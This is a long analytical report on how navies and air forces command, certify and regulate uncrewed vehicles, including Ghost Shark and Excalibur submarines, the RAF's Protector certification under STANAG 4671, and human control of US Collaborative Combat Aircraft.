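Australia is further ahead. It is spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, and its navy is already receiving them, according to *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Defence Ministers, 2026). Payloads for Australia's underwater vehicles include sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video that shows a 12-tube drone launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. A mast could raise an antenna above the water without exposing the whole hull, though radar might still detect the mast.

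The Australian announcement does not identify the unit that will command the Ghost Sharks. Officials expect them to work alongside crewed submarines, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* (2026), so submariners will probably have a large say in commanding them. In Britain, Royal Navy operators controlled Excalibur during an exercise in August 2025. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that a commodore called the exercise a big step towards operating such vehicles interchangeably with Australia.

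The US Navy has been more explicit about command. The Submarine Force's *Commander's Intent 3.0* (2020) counts UUVs among the forces that submarine commanders lead, from preparation for service through combat. An unmanned surface vessel passes to a different chain of command when it deploys, but the submarine force normally keeps operational control of its own units. This suits vehicles out of contact because the people who send them out also know where the crewed submarines are.

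Neither Britain nor Australia has disclosed much about what its vehicles may decide alone. The US definition Tokarick quotes allows a pre-programmed mission or one that adapts in real time. Tokarick imagines a warship launching a UUV to find and track a merchant ship suspected of carrying weapons material. The UUV sends data by satellite at intervals and eventually hands over the task. If the merchant ship entered another country's waters, a submarine captain would recognise that deciding whether to follow it had diplomatic consequences. The UUV's planners have to anticipate that situation and set a boundary before launch.

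### When a vehicle misses its call

Operators usually learn that something is wrong when a UUV fails to make contact on schedule. It may have sunk, met a strong current or stayed down because a ship was overhead. Operators need to agree beforehand how long to wait before they start a search, warn nearby submarines or assume that someone has captured the vehicle. The vehicle also needs instructions for what to do when it cannot make contact.

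| Problem | Possible response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ships overhead at the time of a call | Stay down and try later | Operators may think the vehicle is lost |
| Uncertain position | Come up for a satellite fix | The vehicle may reveal itself or hit a ship |
| Low battery | Go to a recovery point | The mission has to keep energy in reserve |
| Leak | Drop a weight and float up | The vehicle may drift into foreign hands |
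| Capture | Erase data or self-destruct | An explosion could injure whoever is handling it |

Some unmanned craft already have a self-destruct function to hide who owns them or what data they hold, according to Lee (2026) in *Reassessing Coastal State Rights and Jurisdiction under UNCLOS*.

Bain reports that Britain's Naval Authority is drafting categories that sort failures by their consequences. The categories separate failures that never lead to danger from those that could do so eventually or immediately, and treat loss of the mission separately. Distinguishing mission loss from danger is useful because a failed sonar can end a mission without endangering anyone, while a faulty ballast valve could make the vehicle surface under a ferry.

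### Keeping submarines apart

Submarine designers make their boats as quiet as possible, and crews avoid using active sonar because it would give them away. Two submerged submarines may therefore fail to notice each other. Navies plan their movements in advance to separate them by area, depth or time.

In NATO and allied navies, a headquarters called a submarine operating authority does this for a large region. Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* compares its role to air traffic control, except that the authority generally works from prior notice and does not direct boats as they move. For example, if live gunnery would endanger a submarine's sensors, the authority reroutes the submarine or advises the gunners to change their plans.

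In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided. At the time, France did not take part in NATO's arrangements for managing water space, and both boats were very quiet. Hydro International attributes the accident mainly to procedure and argues that the two navies could have avoided it without revealing operational secrets.

The system already allows vessels to be out of contact, which suits UUVs, but changing a UUV's plan during a mission is harder than changing a crewed submarine's. A crewed submarine can pick up a broadcast and leave its area. A UUV running deep will receive nothing until its next scheduled contact, so the authority has to keep the water reserved and move the crewed boat instead. The table gives the area that a vehicle moving at 3 knots could reach from its last known position.

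| Time since last contact | Greatest distance travelled | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 nautical miles | 28 square nautical miles |
| 6 hours | 18 nautical miles | 1,018 square nautical miles |
| 12 hours | 36 nautical miles | 4,072 square nautical miles |
| 24 hours | 72 nautical miles | 16,286 square nautical miles |

The last area, which covers every direction the vehicle might have taken, is about a third larger than Switzerland. If the vehicle reliably stays within a mile of a planned track, a day's run takes up only about 150 square miles. The better a navy's evidence that its UUVs follow their plans, the less sea it has to close to its own submarines. However, an undetected half-knot current would carry the vehicle 12 miles off track in a day. A vehicle that may chase ships also needs far more room than one on a fixed route.

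Separation by depth is less reliable for a vehicle that may break down. If a UUV in the shallow layer floods, it sinks through the layer assigned to the submarine below. If one in the deep layer drops its emergency weight, it rises through the layer above.

Planners also have to limit what data they load into the vehicle. If an enemy recovered the vehicle, a stored list of areas to avoid could help them work out where submarines patrol, so it is safer to store only the area the vehicle may use.

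The published rules cover little of this. The US Submarine Force can fit UUVs into the same scheme as its crewed boats, but the detailed procedures are not public. The COLREGs deal with surface traffic, and the IMO Code covers only surface ships. The Defence Maritime Regulator includes submersibles in its guide to autonomous systems but does not explain how to assign water to them. For civilian vehicles, Hydro International found no body overseeing underwater movements, only informal agreements and occasional requests for information. Academic institutions had accidentally placed recording buoys in known submarine operating areas. A navy could therefore keep its UUV clear of every allied submarine and still have it collide with an oil company's survey vehicle.

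### Article 20 and the duty to surface

Article 20 of UNCLOS requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag in the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Its 1958 predecessor mentioned only submarines. UNCLOS Debate's *Underwater Drones* reads the added words as covering autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, which seems right. The duty applies to innocent passage. Vessels that normally operate under water may stay submerged in most international straits and beyond the territorial sea.

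To follow this rule, a UUV has to determine for itself when it has reached the boundary. If its position is uncertain by a mile, it should surface at least 13 miles from the coast. Excalibur or Ghost Shark could carry a flag and lights on a mast. The smallest vehicles in Tokarick's survey were 3 to 9 inches in diameter, and a flag on one of those would be hard to see from a passing ship. A radio beacon that identified the owner would work better, although Article 20 does not mention one. It is simplest to program small vehicles to keep out of foreign territorial seas.

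Even a vehicle that surfaces and shows its flag may have no right to enter another state's territorial sea. UNCLOS gives rights of passage to ships, and some states may not accept that a small UUV is one. Lee notes that the US Navy's 2022 handbook claims navigational rights for the United States "with such watercraft", without claiming that each craft is a ship. A warship may not launch a military device during innocent passage, but Lee says it could launch a UUV outside the territorial sea and let it enter alone.

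Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences if a vehicle stays submerged. One view is that its passage cannot be innocent, because the coastal state cannot check what a hidden vessel is doing. The International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case gives this view some support, since the court considered the manner of British warships' passage.

Lee argues instead that staying submerged breaches a separate duty but does not end the right of innocent passage. UNCLOS lists the activities that make passage non-innocent, including intelligence gathering, and travelling submerged is not on the list. Lee argues that a coastal state should use force only to make the vessel surface, and that it is unclear when even this is lawful. Once the vessel surfaces, the state must let it continue unless the state can identify a prohibited activity.

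Depth charges work poorly as a warning when nobody is aboard. Sweden has used them to force submarines to the surface, and a crew that hears one understands what it means. A UUV may detect only a loud noise, and its failure to respond could look like defiance. Lee also expects states to use force more readily against vehicles without crews. A navy could program its UUVs to surface after a nearby explosion, but then anyone with a few small charges could capture them.

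A damaged vehicle may be unable to comply. UNCLOS allows a ship to stop during passage because of distress, but this exception does not mention staying submerged. If a flooded UUV is lying on the seabed, its owner can do little except tell the coastal state and ask to recover it, and an owner who was spying has a reason to keep quiet. The Defence Maritime Regulator says Britain keeps a naval salvage team at high readiness, but the team would need permission to work in foreign territorial waters. If the vehicle floats, it meets the duty to surface but has no crew to explain its presence, and the coastal state may remove it, as China did with the American glider in 2016. The British guide omits the details of individual UNCLOS articles, so operators have to look elsewhere for advice on Article 20.

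### Safety without a crew

Safety rules for crewed submarines are largely meant to protect the crew. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify the systems that keep water out and help a submarine recover from flooding. A UUV needs no escape hatch or breathable air, and its owner may accept a higher risk of losing it. Bain expects that standards and safety factors could change where no lives are at risk, for example to allow a lighter structure.

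The Naval Authority still certifies anything about the mission equipment that could endanger life. According to Bain, this includes dangerous cargo and the safety and firing chain of weapons. UUVs can also get a certificate through the cleared-range route, which requires that an operator be able to take control if traffic comes too close. A submerged vehicle could meet that condition only if it stayed within reach of a good acoustic link or trailed a cable or an antenna.

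A UUV's batteries are most dangerous to people in port, where a fire during charging could kill a technician, whereas a fire in mid-ocean may destroy only the vehicle. A vehicle that leaked at depth may surface with pressurized gas trapped inside, so mechanics need a way to vent the gas before they open the hull. If a torpedo returns unfired, handlers have to confirm that it is safe before they approach, even if the fault that ended the mission also cut off the vehicle's status reports.

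The strictest requirements apply when a UUV travels inside a crewed submarine. Under Project Scylla, Britain has launched and recovered vehicles from a submarine in the Mediterranean, according to the Royal Navy (2025). Scott reports in *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability* that the system uses the torpedo tubes of Astute-class submarines and should enter initial service in the 2026–27 financial year. A damaged battery could therefore end up close to the crew and their torpedoes. The navy has to hold the vehicle to the same standard for fire, gas and flooding as other equipment aboard.

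Recovery also requires bringing two submerged craft together, which water-space management normally prevents. An acoustic link works fairly well at short range, so the submarine's crew can check the vehicle for leaks and read its battery temperature before taking it aboard. If the vehicle does not respond, the captain must be free to leave it behind, and its planners must already have given it somewhere else to go.

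## How Britain certified the Protector aircraft

An unmanned aircraft that fails can fall on a town, whereas a failed underwater vehicle usually sinks away from people. Air forces have therefore mostly flown large drones over war zones, over the sea or in airspace closed to other traffic. Britain wanted to fly the Protector RG Mk1, the Royal Air Force's version of the American MQ-9B, more freely, so it put the aircraft through nearly the same approval process as a crewed one.

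### What the certificate permits

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued Protector's military type certificate on 29 April 2025. The aircraft's maker, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), says in *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) that it may operate without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas. Defence Equipment & Support, which buys equipment for the British armed forces, used much the same words in a statement quoted by the UK Defence Journal.

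The RAF soon used this freedom. On 12 May 2025 a Protector flew from its base at RAF Waddington to RAF Marham, showing that it could divert to another airfield, according to Shephard's *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*. In June 2026 one flew more than 2,000 nautical miles to Cyprus in about 13.5 hours, through the airspace of France, Italy, Malta and Greece. By contrast, the older Reaper could not routinely use civil controlled airspace and had to reach its theatre by restricted routes or other means, according to sUAS News' *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit* (2026). *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the first operational sorties in British airspace followed in the autumn, when Protectors helped to track Russian warships.

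Certification "without geographic restrictions" still has other limits. It covers the aircraft's design, so the aircraft must stay within the design's limits on weight, speed and weather. The certificate does not license the crew or grant permission to enter another country. Weapons needed separate trials, which are now complete, according to Aviation Week's *RAF Protector Clears Weapons Qualification Hurdles*.

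### Type certification step by step

Certification starts when the applicant tells the authority how it means to use the aircraft and the two agree which paragraphs of an airworthiness code apply. The authority can add special conditions for unusual features, but *STANAG 4671*, the NATO standard that Britain used, requires it to define them at the beginning of the process. British boatbuilders, who complain that officials changed their expectations late in a project, would probably welcome a similar rule.

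Next, the applicant must prove by calculation, ground test or flight test that the design complies with each paragraph. GA-ASI used three test aircraft and loaded a complete airframe to the greatest forces the design must withstand. It also tested for bird strikes, hail and metal fatigue. The fatigue test simulated 120,000 flight hours, three times the planned life of 40,000, in case the test airframe was stronger than average. The evidence filled more than 140,000 pages.

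The authority then issues the certificate, which records the approved configuration and any exemptions. A named person holds the certificate, and for Protector this is Group Captain Neil Venables, the Type Airworthiness Authority at Defence Equipment & Support. In Britain a further document, the Release to Service, authorises the armed forces to fly the type within set limits.

After certification, the operator has to keep each aircraft in the condition the authority approved. The maker supplies instructions for inspecting and repairing the aircraft and replacing worn parts. Protector has no pilot aboard to report an odd vibration, so its engineers depend on what its sensors record.

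Changes to the aircraft can reopen certification. NATO ties certification to the aircraft's declared uses, so new missions may require a new approval. For example, *New Images Show RAF Protector RG1 Operating from Akrotiri* (Greet, 2026) describes photographs of a Protector carrying what is believed to be a pod for intercepting signals. Under the NATO standard, such equipment must not disrupt the aircraft's handling or interfere with its electronics.

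### A code for light aircraft, without the cabin

STANAG 4671 applies mainly to fixed-wing military drones that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms and regularly share airspace with other traffic. NATO derived it from CS-23, the European code for light crewed aeroplanes, and kept the original paragraph numbers. It still lists the rules on oxygen supplies and passenger seating, but marks each one "not applicable". The rules on structure, engines and electrical systems carry over with modest changes.

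British projects at sea have to apply the principle of equivalence to each vessel separately. NATO's drafters did much of this work for aircraft once, on behalf of all projects. For example, they moved the cockpit voice recorder to the ground control station because that is where the crew talk.

They also wrote two new parts, on the data link and the control station. The first edition, from 2009, includes the following requirements.

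| Subject | What NATO requires |
|---|---|
| Link reliability | No single failure of the link may cause a hazardous event or worse |
| Delay | The flight manual must state the delay between command and response, which must not make the flight unsafe |
| Warning | The crew must get a visible and audible alarm if the link fails completely |
| Lost link | The aircraft must follow an approved plan and try to reconnect by itself |
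| Displays | Airspeed, altitude, heading or track, position, remaining fuel and engine condition must always be visible |
| Handover | A station may not disconnect until the next one has confirmed that it has control |

NATO's guidance suggests that an aircraft that loses its link might fly to a safe site chosen in advance, turn back towards the point where it last had a signal, or circle. The control station should predict and display the aircraft's position so that the crew can tell air traffic controllers what to expect. The aircraft also needs a way to end a flight safely after a critical failure. Destroying it in the air does not meet this requirement, because the debris could still hit people on the ground.

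The standard has large gaps, some of them deliberate. It does not cover protection of the link against jamming, crew training, weapons release or the means of avoiding other aircraft. It also excludes flight that the crew cannot predict, so it poorly suits aircraft that choose their own manoeuvres alongside crewed fighters. Protector met the second edition. According to NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), the current third edition still leaves others to deal with cyber security and the equipment needed for access to airspace.

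Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, accepts the third edition only with additions. Its *Certified Category UAS* notes that designers and authorities had made little use of the standard by about 2021, so it lacked a proven safety record. DASA also wants weapons to enter a predetermined safe state when the link fails, and proof of safe release that does not depend on anything a pilot aboard would have felt or seen.

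### How often an aircraft may fail

Codes for crewed aircraft treat any crash as catastrophic because it will probably kill the people aboard. An unmanned aircraft endangers only people on the ground or in other aircraft. NATO therefore classes a failure as catastrophic if it could lead to uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that might kill someone. If the crew or the software can still steer the aircraft to an empty field, the failure is only "hazardous", even if the landing destroys the aircraft. This is the biggest change from the crewed rules, since it gives designers a reason to put keeping control of the aircraft ahead of saving it.

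Failures with more serious results have to be rarer. The first edition uses five bands of probability, and the last column shows what each one means for a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year.

| NATO's term | Chance per flight hour | At 10,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than once in 100 years |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Once in 10 to 100 years |
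| Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Once in 1 to 10 years |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Frequent | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 10 times a year |

Each catastrophic failure should be extremely improbable. If the fleet lost one aircraft per million flight hours, expected losses would be 0.01 a year, or 0.25 over 25 years. The chance of losing at least one aircraft in those 25 years would be about 22 per cent.

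However, the limit applies separately to each of the many ways an aircraft can fail. Ten independent faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance per hour, add up to a chance of about one in 100,000 per hour. NATO accepts that total for all catastrophic failures combined as a fallback when current technology cannot meet the individual targets. At that rate, the fleet would lose an average of 0.1 aircraft a year, or 2.5 over 25 years, with a 92 per cent chance of losing at least one in that period.

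No air force could demonstrate such rates by flying. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million flight hours without a failure, or 300 years at 10,000 hours a year. GA-ASI's drones have flown more than eight million hours, but mostly as earlier designs. Engineers instead work out how separate faults could combine. If an aircraft needs only one of two flight computers, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, so NATO expects a search for common causes. With narrow exceptions, it also allows no single failure to have a catastrophic effect.

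Failure rates are harder to estimate for software, so the standard controls how developers write and check it. The first edition assigns software that could cause a catastrophe by itself to the second strictest of civil aviation's five levels, whereas such software on an airliner would be assigned to the strictest. On Protector, GA-ASI kept the mission software strictly separate from the software that flies the aircraft.

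#### From crashes to deaths

The number of people a crash kills depends on where the aircraft comes down, so a crash rate alone does not show how many people will die. *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), guidance for civil drones from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The target was chosen to match the risk that the public already accepts from crewed aircraft.

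Suppose a falling aircraft kills everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres. It would kill five people on average in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and 0.05 in farmland with 50. An aircraft that crashed once in a million hours would therefore cause five deaths per million hours if it flew only over the city, which is five times the European target. It would meet the target over farmland even if it crashed ten times as often.

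The example exaggerates the danger in the city, since buildings shelter many people and no Protector will spend all its flying hours over a city. But it shows that some routes are safer than others even when the aircraft is allowed to fly over populated areas, so a planner who can send it along the coast still has good reason to do so.

### From "see and avoid" to "detect and avoid"

Under the rules of the air, pilots must watch for other traffic even when a controller is directing them, and they give way under rules similar to those at sea. This depends on a pilot being aboard to see other aircraft. When nobody is aboard, sensors have to find them instead, so regulators now use the term "detect and avoid".

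Most aircraft in busy airspace carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals from radars and other aircraft. Many also broadcast their position. An unmanned aircraft can pick up both kinds of signal at long range, but gliders, balloons and some light aircraft send neither. The unmanned aircraft needs its own radar or cameras to find them.

The software then estimates the closest point of approach, using the same calculation as ships but in three dimensions. American civil standards for larger drones define a zone around the aircraft for ordinary flight. Another aircraft breaches the zone if it is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically and is less than about 35 seconds away. Outside the zone, the remote pilot has time to choose a turn and agree it with a controller. If the other aircraft gets much closer, a separate collision-avoidance system has to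 order an immediate manoeuvre.

If a drone flying at 200 knots meets a light aircraft flying at 100 knots head-on, they close at 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles a minute. A radar that detects the light aircraft at 6 miles gives 72 seconds' warning, which leaves the remote pilot 37 seconds before the zone's time limit. A pilot looking out of a window who first noticed it at 1.5 miles would have only 18 seconds' warning. The remote pilot also has to allow for delay in the link, because the two aircraft get about 150 metres closer every second.

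The collision-avoidance system that airliners use only partly solves the problem for drones. DASA warns that its calculations may assume performance that a drone lacks. They are generally based on a pilot responding within about five seconds and climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. A heavily loaded drone may be unable to climb that fast, and a pilot controlling it by satellite may respond late. If the link has failed, the drone must carry out the system's instruction itself or rely on other aircraft to keep clear.

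Flight trials have been encouraging but few. In June 2018 NASA flew Ikhana, a research version of the older MQ-9, through airspace shared with other aircraft, without the usual chase aircraft to watch for traffic. Ikhana carried an air-to-air radar, an airliner-type collision-avoidance system and a receiver for position broadcasts. The flight showed that this equipment can work together, but a single flight provides little evidence of how often it would miss a glider.

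Most of the evidence for Protector concerns whether the aircraft is sound. GA-ASI's list of certification tests does not include a trial against other aircraft. The aircraft flew to Cyprus under normal air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft apart and nearly all aircraft carry transponders. The flight is therefore good evidence that Protector can follow instructions and fit into controlled traffic, but much weaker evidence about uncontrolled airspace, where DASA describes the ability to see and avoid other aircraft as a key condition of entry. DASA had not yet written design rules for detect and avoid, so Australian projects had to propose their own.

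### Article 8 and due regard

Under Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, an aircraft that can fly without a pilot may not do so over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. States must also control such flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) interprets "without a pilot" as "without a pilot on board", which includes remotely piloted aircraft.

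Article 8 does not bind Protector, because Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft and excludes those in military service. But the practical result is much the same for a flight over land, because Article 3 also forbids military aircraft to fly over another state without permission. It also requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military ones.

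A type certificate can make it easier to get permission to fly in another country's airspace, but the aircraft still needs that permission. Under STANAG 4671, an aircraft that meets the standard should have "streamlined approval" on airworthiness grounds to fly in the airspace of other NATO members that have ratified the standard. Malta is not in NATO, so Britain could not rely on this provision for the whole route to Cyprus.

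Over the high seas, a military aircraft needs no state's permission to fly and may leave air traffic control if its crew take responsibility for avoiding other aircraft, which crews call operating with due regard. This suits a patrol that has to change height suddenly to follow a warship, or that does not want to broadcast its position. The pilots of a crewed aircraft avoid others by eye and radar, but an unmanned aircraft needs either sensors that can detect aircraft without relying on their transponders, or a ship or ground station that watches the area by radar.

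DASA treats due regard as a last resort for drones that lack equipment to avoid traffic, and as possibly their only way into some airspace. This seems backwards for safety, because the aircraft least able to detect others would be flying without air traffic control. Due regard for these drones is acceptable only if something else, such as a ship's radar, detects other traffic.

### The pilot on the ground

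STANAG 4671 gives one crew member, the "designated UAV operator", overall responsibility for the safety of the flight. NATO describes this person as equivalent to the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. This means that someone can be held legally responsible for the flight and that air traffic controllers have someone to talk to. Air forces have had little trouble accepting a commander on the ground, whereas naval lawyers argue over whether a warship's crew can be ashore.

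The crew must be large enough to navigate, control the flight path, talk to controllers, monitor the equipment and make command decisions without excessive workload. On a 13.5-hour flight, a remote crew can hand over to another crew halfway through, which pilots in a small cockpit cannot do. Each change of shift adds the risk that a new pilot will misunderstand a setting or a clearance. NATO's handover rule prevents a gap in control, but the pilots still have to brief each other.

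NATO leaves qualifications to national authorities, and the RAF treats flying remotely piloted aircraft as a pilot's job. In 2013 it awarded wings to the first pilots it had trained specifically for these aircraft. Earlier crews had come from conventional aircraft. For international civil flights, ICAO has had standards for a remote pilot licence since 2022, separate from those for the ordinary pilot licence. Like remote operators at sea, a remote pilot does not need escape drills but does need extra training in working through a data link. A remote pilot must also know the rules of the air, instrument flying and radio procedure as well as any airline pilot does.

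When the link fails, the pilot is in the same position as the master of an unmanned ship, but has less time because an aircraft cannot stop and wait.

### Eleven years and $500 million

GA-ASI reports that it invested more than $500 million over 11 years to develop an aircraft that meets the NATO standard. That figure covers development as well as paperwork. It would come to over $31 million per aircraft if divided among the 16 that Britain ordered, but the company is also selling the MQ-9B to Belgium, Canada, Poland, Japan, Taiwan, India and the United States. If divided among 100 aircraft, it would be about $5 million each.

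The delay may have mattered more to Britain. The first Protector flew in September 2020 (Chuter, 2020, *Britain's new Protector drone completes maiden flight*). In November 2023 the Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that it hoped to have the certificate, and access to civil controlled airspace, in 2024. The certificate came in April 2025, and the flight to Cyprus followed more than a year later. The RAF will receive its remaining aircraft through 2027, according to Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*.

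The wait for certification looks worthwhile for an aircraft designed to fly for 40,000 hours. The RAF can fly Protector abroad without closing airspace to others or packing it into a transport aircraft. Protector can also divert around bad weather and patrol Britain's own coasts, and other buyers can reuse much of the certification evidence. Certification would be much harder to justify for an aircraft meant to fly only over battlefields, where it would not need a certificate.

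The same process would be impractical for cheap aircraft. If an air force bought 100 drones at $1 million each, a $500 million programme would add $5 million to the cost of each one. Even across 1,000 drones, it would add $500,000 each, half the purchase price. The design would also be out of date long before 11 years had passed, and every important change would need more evidence.

NATO already has a simpler process for drones of up to 150 kilograms, because the full codes do not suit them. Its *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) sets out the minimum evidence needed to certify them. STANAG 4671 also lets authorities accept a higher failure rate if they restrict where an aircraft flies, or if its low weight or speed would make an impact less dangerous.

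This lets air forces vary the evidence they require while keeping the same safety target. A cheap drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours crashes 100 times as often as one that meets the one-in-a-million figure. Over land with a hundredth as many people, it would endanger the public about equally, provided that it was no more destructive when it fell. The restriction has to be dependable, however, because the lower standard is no longer justified if the drone loses its link and drifts from an empty range towards a town. The parts that keep it inside its area, or bring it down before it leaves, should therefore get the strictest testing, even if the rest of the aircraft is nearly disposable.

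The number of crashes also depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 drones each flew 200 hours, they would log 200,000 hours and, at that rate, crash about 20 times. An air force might accept those losses over the sea, but it could not reasonably accept them over Lincolnshire, where Protector is based.

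## Autonomous aircraft flying with crewed fighters

Protector's crew on the ground stay in charge of one aircraft throughout its flight. The US Air Force wants a looser arrangement for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned jets that will carry missiles and sensors and fly alongside crewed fighters. A person gives a CCA a task, such as searching a block of sky, and software chooses the turns, speeds and heights. That person may be a fighter pilot busy flying another aircraft.

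### The aircraft in late 2026

The Air Force is buying two designs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, or Fury, followed on 31 October, 556 days after development began. The Fury made that flight semi-autonomously, without a remote pilot at the controls, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production as the FQ-42 and FQ-44, dropping the Y that marks a prototype. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

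Ordinary airmen have flown the prototypes unusually early. In April the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs in combat, ran a series of YFQ-44A flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California without engineers or test pilots at the controls. The UK Defence Journal reported that in July the unit flew both types at Creech in Nevada, with crewed aircraft in the same airspace. Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that proper teaming trials were still to come in September.

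Both types have now fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so in July, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported the YFQ-42A's test on 1 December. Each missile flew at a "digital target", which existed only as data. The shots are good evidence that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the data links work, but they provide little evidence of whether the aircraft can find and follow a real enemy.

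Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has gone further with weapons. In December 2025 one destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile, and a year later another hit a ground target with a small guided bomb. An MQ-28 also flew with an American F-15EX fighter near Guam during an exercise in summer 2026, according to Kadidal in *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX*. Arthur (2026) reports in *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* that the Royal Australian Air Force expects to have only ten in operation by 2028.

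### Following one order

At the April exercise, operators used a rugged laptop to load a mission plan, start the taxi and takeoff, and give the aircraft new tasks in flight, an Anduril executive told TWZ (*YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*). The aircraft taxied and took off by itself. In a February test of the YFQ-42A, an operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent commands for more than four hours.

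Fighter pilots have practised on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA. *GA-ASI Achieves Semi-Autonomous Flight Milestone for YFQ-42A* (Hannam, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed one from a cockpit tablet in 2025. An F-35 pilot did much the same in 2026.

Suppose an F-35 pilot wants a CCA to search an area 40 miles ahead and, if it finds a hostile aircraft, to attack it.

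| Step | What happens | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The pilot marks the area and chooses an aircraft | The pilot, by cancelling or sending a new task |
| Plan | Mission software works out a route, a height and where to point the sensors | The pilot or a ground operator, while the link works |
| Manoeuvre | Mission software asks the flight software for a turn | The flight software, if its designers let it refuse unsafe requests |
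| Control | The autopilot moves the control surfaces and throttle | Nobody in practice, because it makes corrections many times a second |
| Weapon | The pilot authorises a shot and the aircraft runs the launch sequence | The pilot, until the sequence is too far along to halt |

An operator who can switch on the autonomy mode can presumably also switch it off, and the flight software would then hold the aircraft steady or bring it home. This would stop the aircraft from continuing its task, but not a missile it had already fired.

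*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the parameters are narrow, such as one identified aircraft within the next 30 seconds, but much harder to reconcile if a pilot can approve attacks on any aircraft in a large area for the next ten minutes.

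"At all times" also cannot be literally true, because an enemy may jam the aircraft's link. The announcement does not cover what happens if the link fails after the pilot has authorised a shot but before the missile leaves. Keeping the American promise would require a rule like Australia's, which makes weapons safe when the link fails, even though an enemy could then stop the shot by jamming the link at the right moment.

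### Two kinds of software

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes two layers of software in a CCA. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft in the air. Mission autonomy turns a person's broad directions into manoeuvre commands for the flight software. Different companies can supply the two layers.

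The layers communicate through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The U.S. Air Force has flown Collins Aerospace's mission software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44, according to its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. In 2025, the same approach let an MQ-20 switch between two companies' mission software in flight.

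The commercial reason for separating them is to avoid depending on one supplier. The Air Force has contracted six companies for mission software and pays a company's full licence fee only if the product meets its crews' needs. It expects to pick a main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027, a year after ordering the aircraft.

Separating flight software from mission software is also meant to improve safety. A fault in the flight software can crash the aircraft within seconds, so engineers want to test it thoroughly and then change it rarely. Mission software has to change often because an enemy will learn to predict how it behaves. If the flight software reliably blocks any manoeuvre that would break the aircraft or fly it into the ground, a bad tactical decision may waste a missile but should not cause a crash. A company could then improve its target-search software without reassessing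 the wings, the engine and the autopilot. The safety filter on MIT's small boats follows the same principle.

Although the flight and mission software are separate, they still need to be tested together, because each could pass its own tests and the pair could still fail. Six suppliers and two aircraft make 12 pairings, before counting versions or weapon loads. A shared standard ensures that both sides interpret a message the same way, but the message can still arrive too late. If the flight software limits a turn to protect the aircraft, the mission software may go on planning as if the aircraft had turned fully, and steer it towards the fighter beside it.

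Weapons make this more likely. A pilot decides when to fire, and the mission software carries out the decision. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms, so firing one changes the aircraft's weight and balance. The autopilot has to adjust at once, perhaps during a hard turn that the mission software has just commanded.

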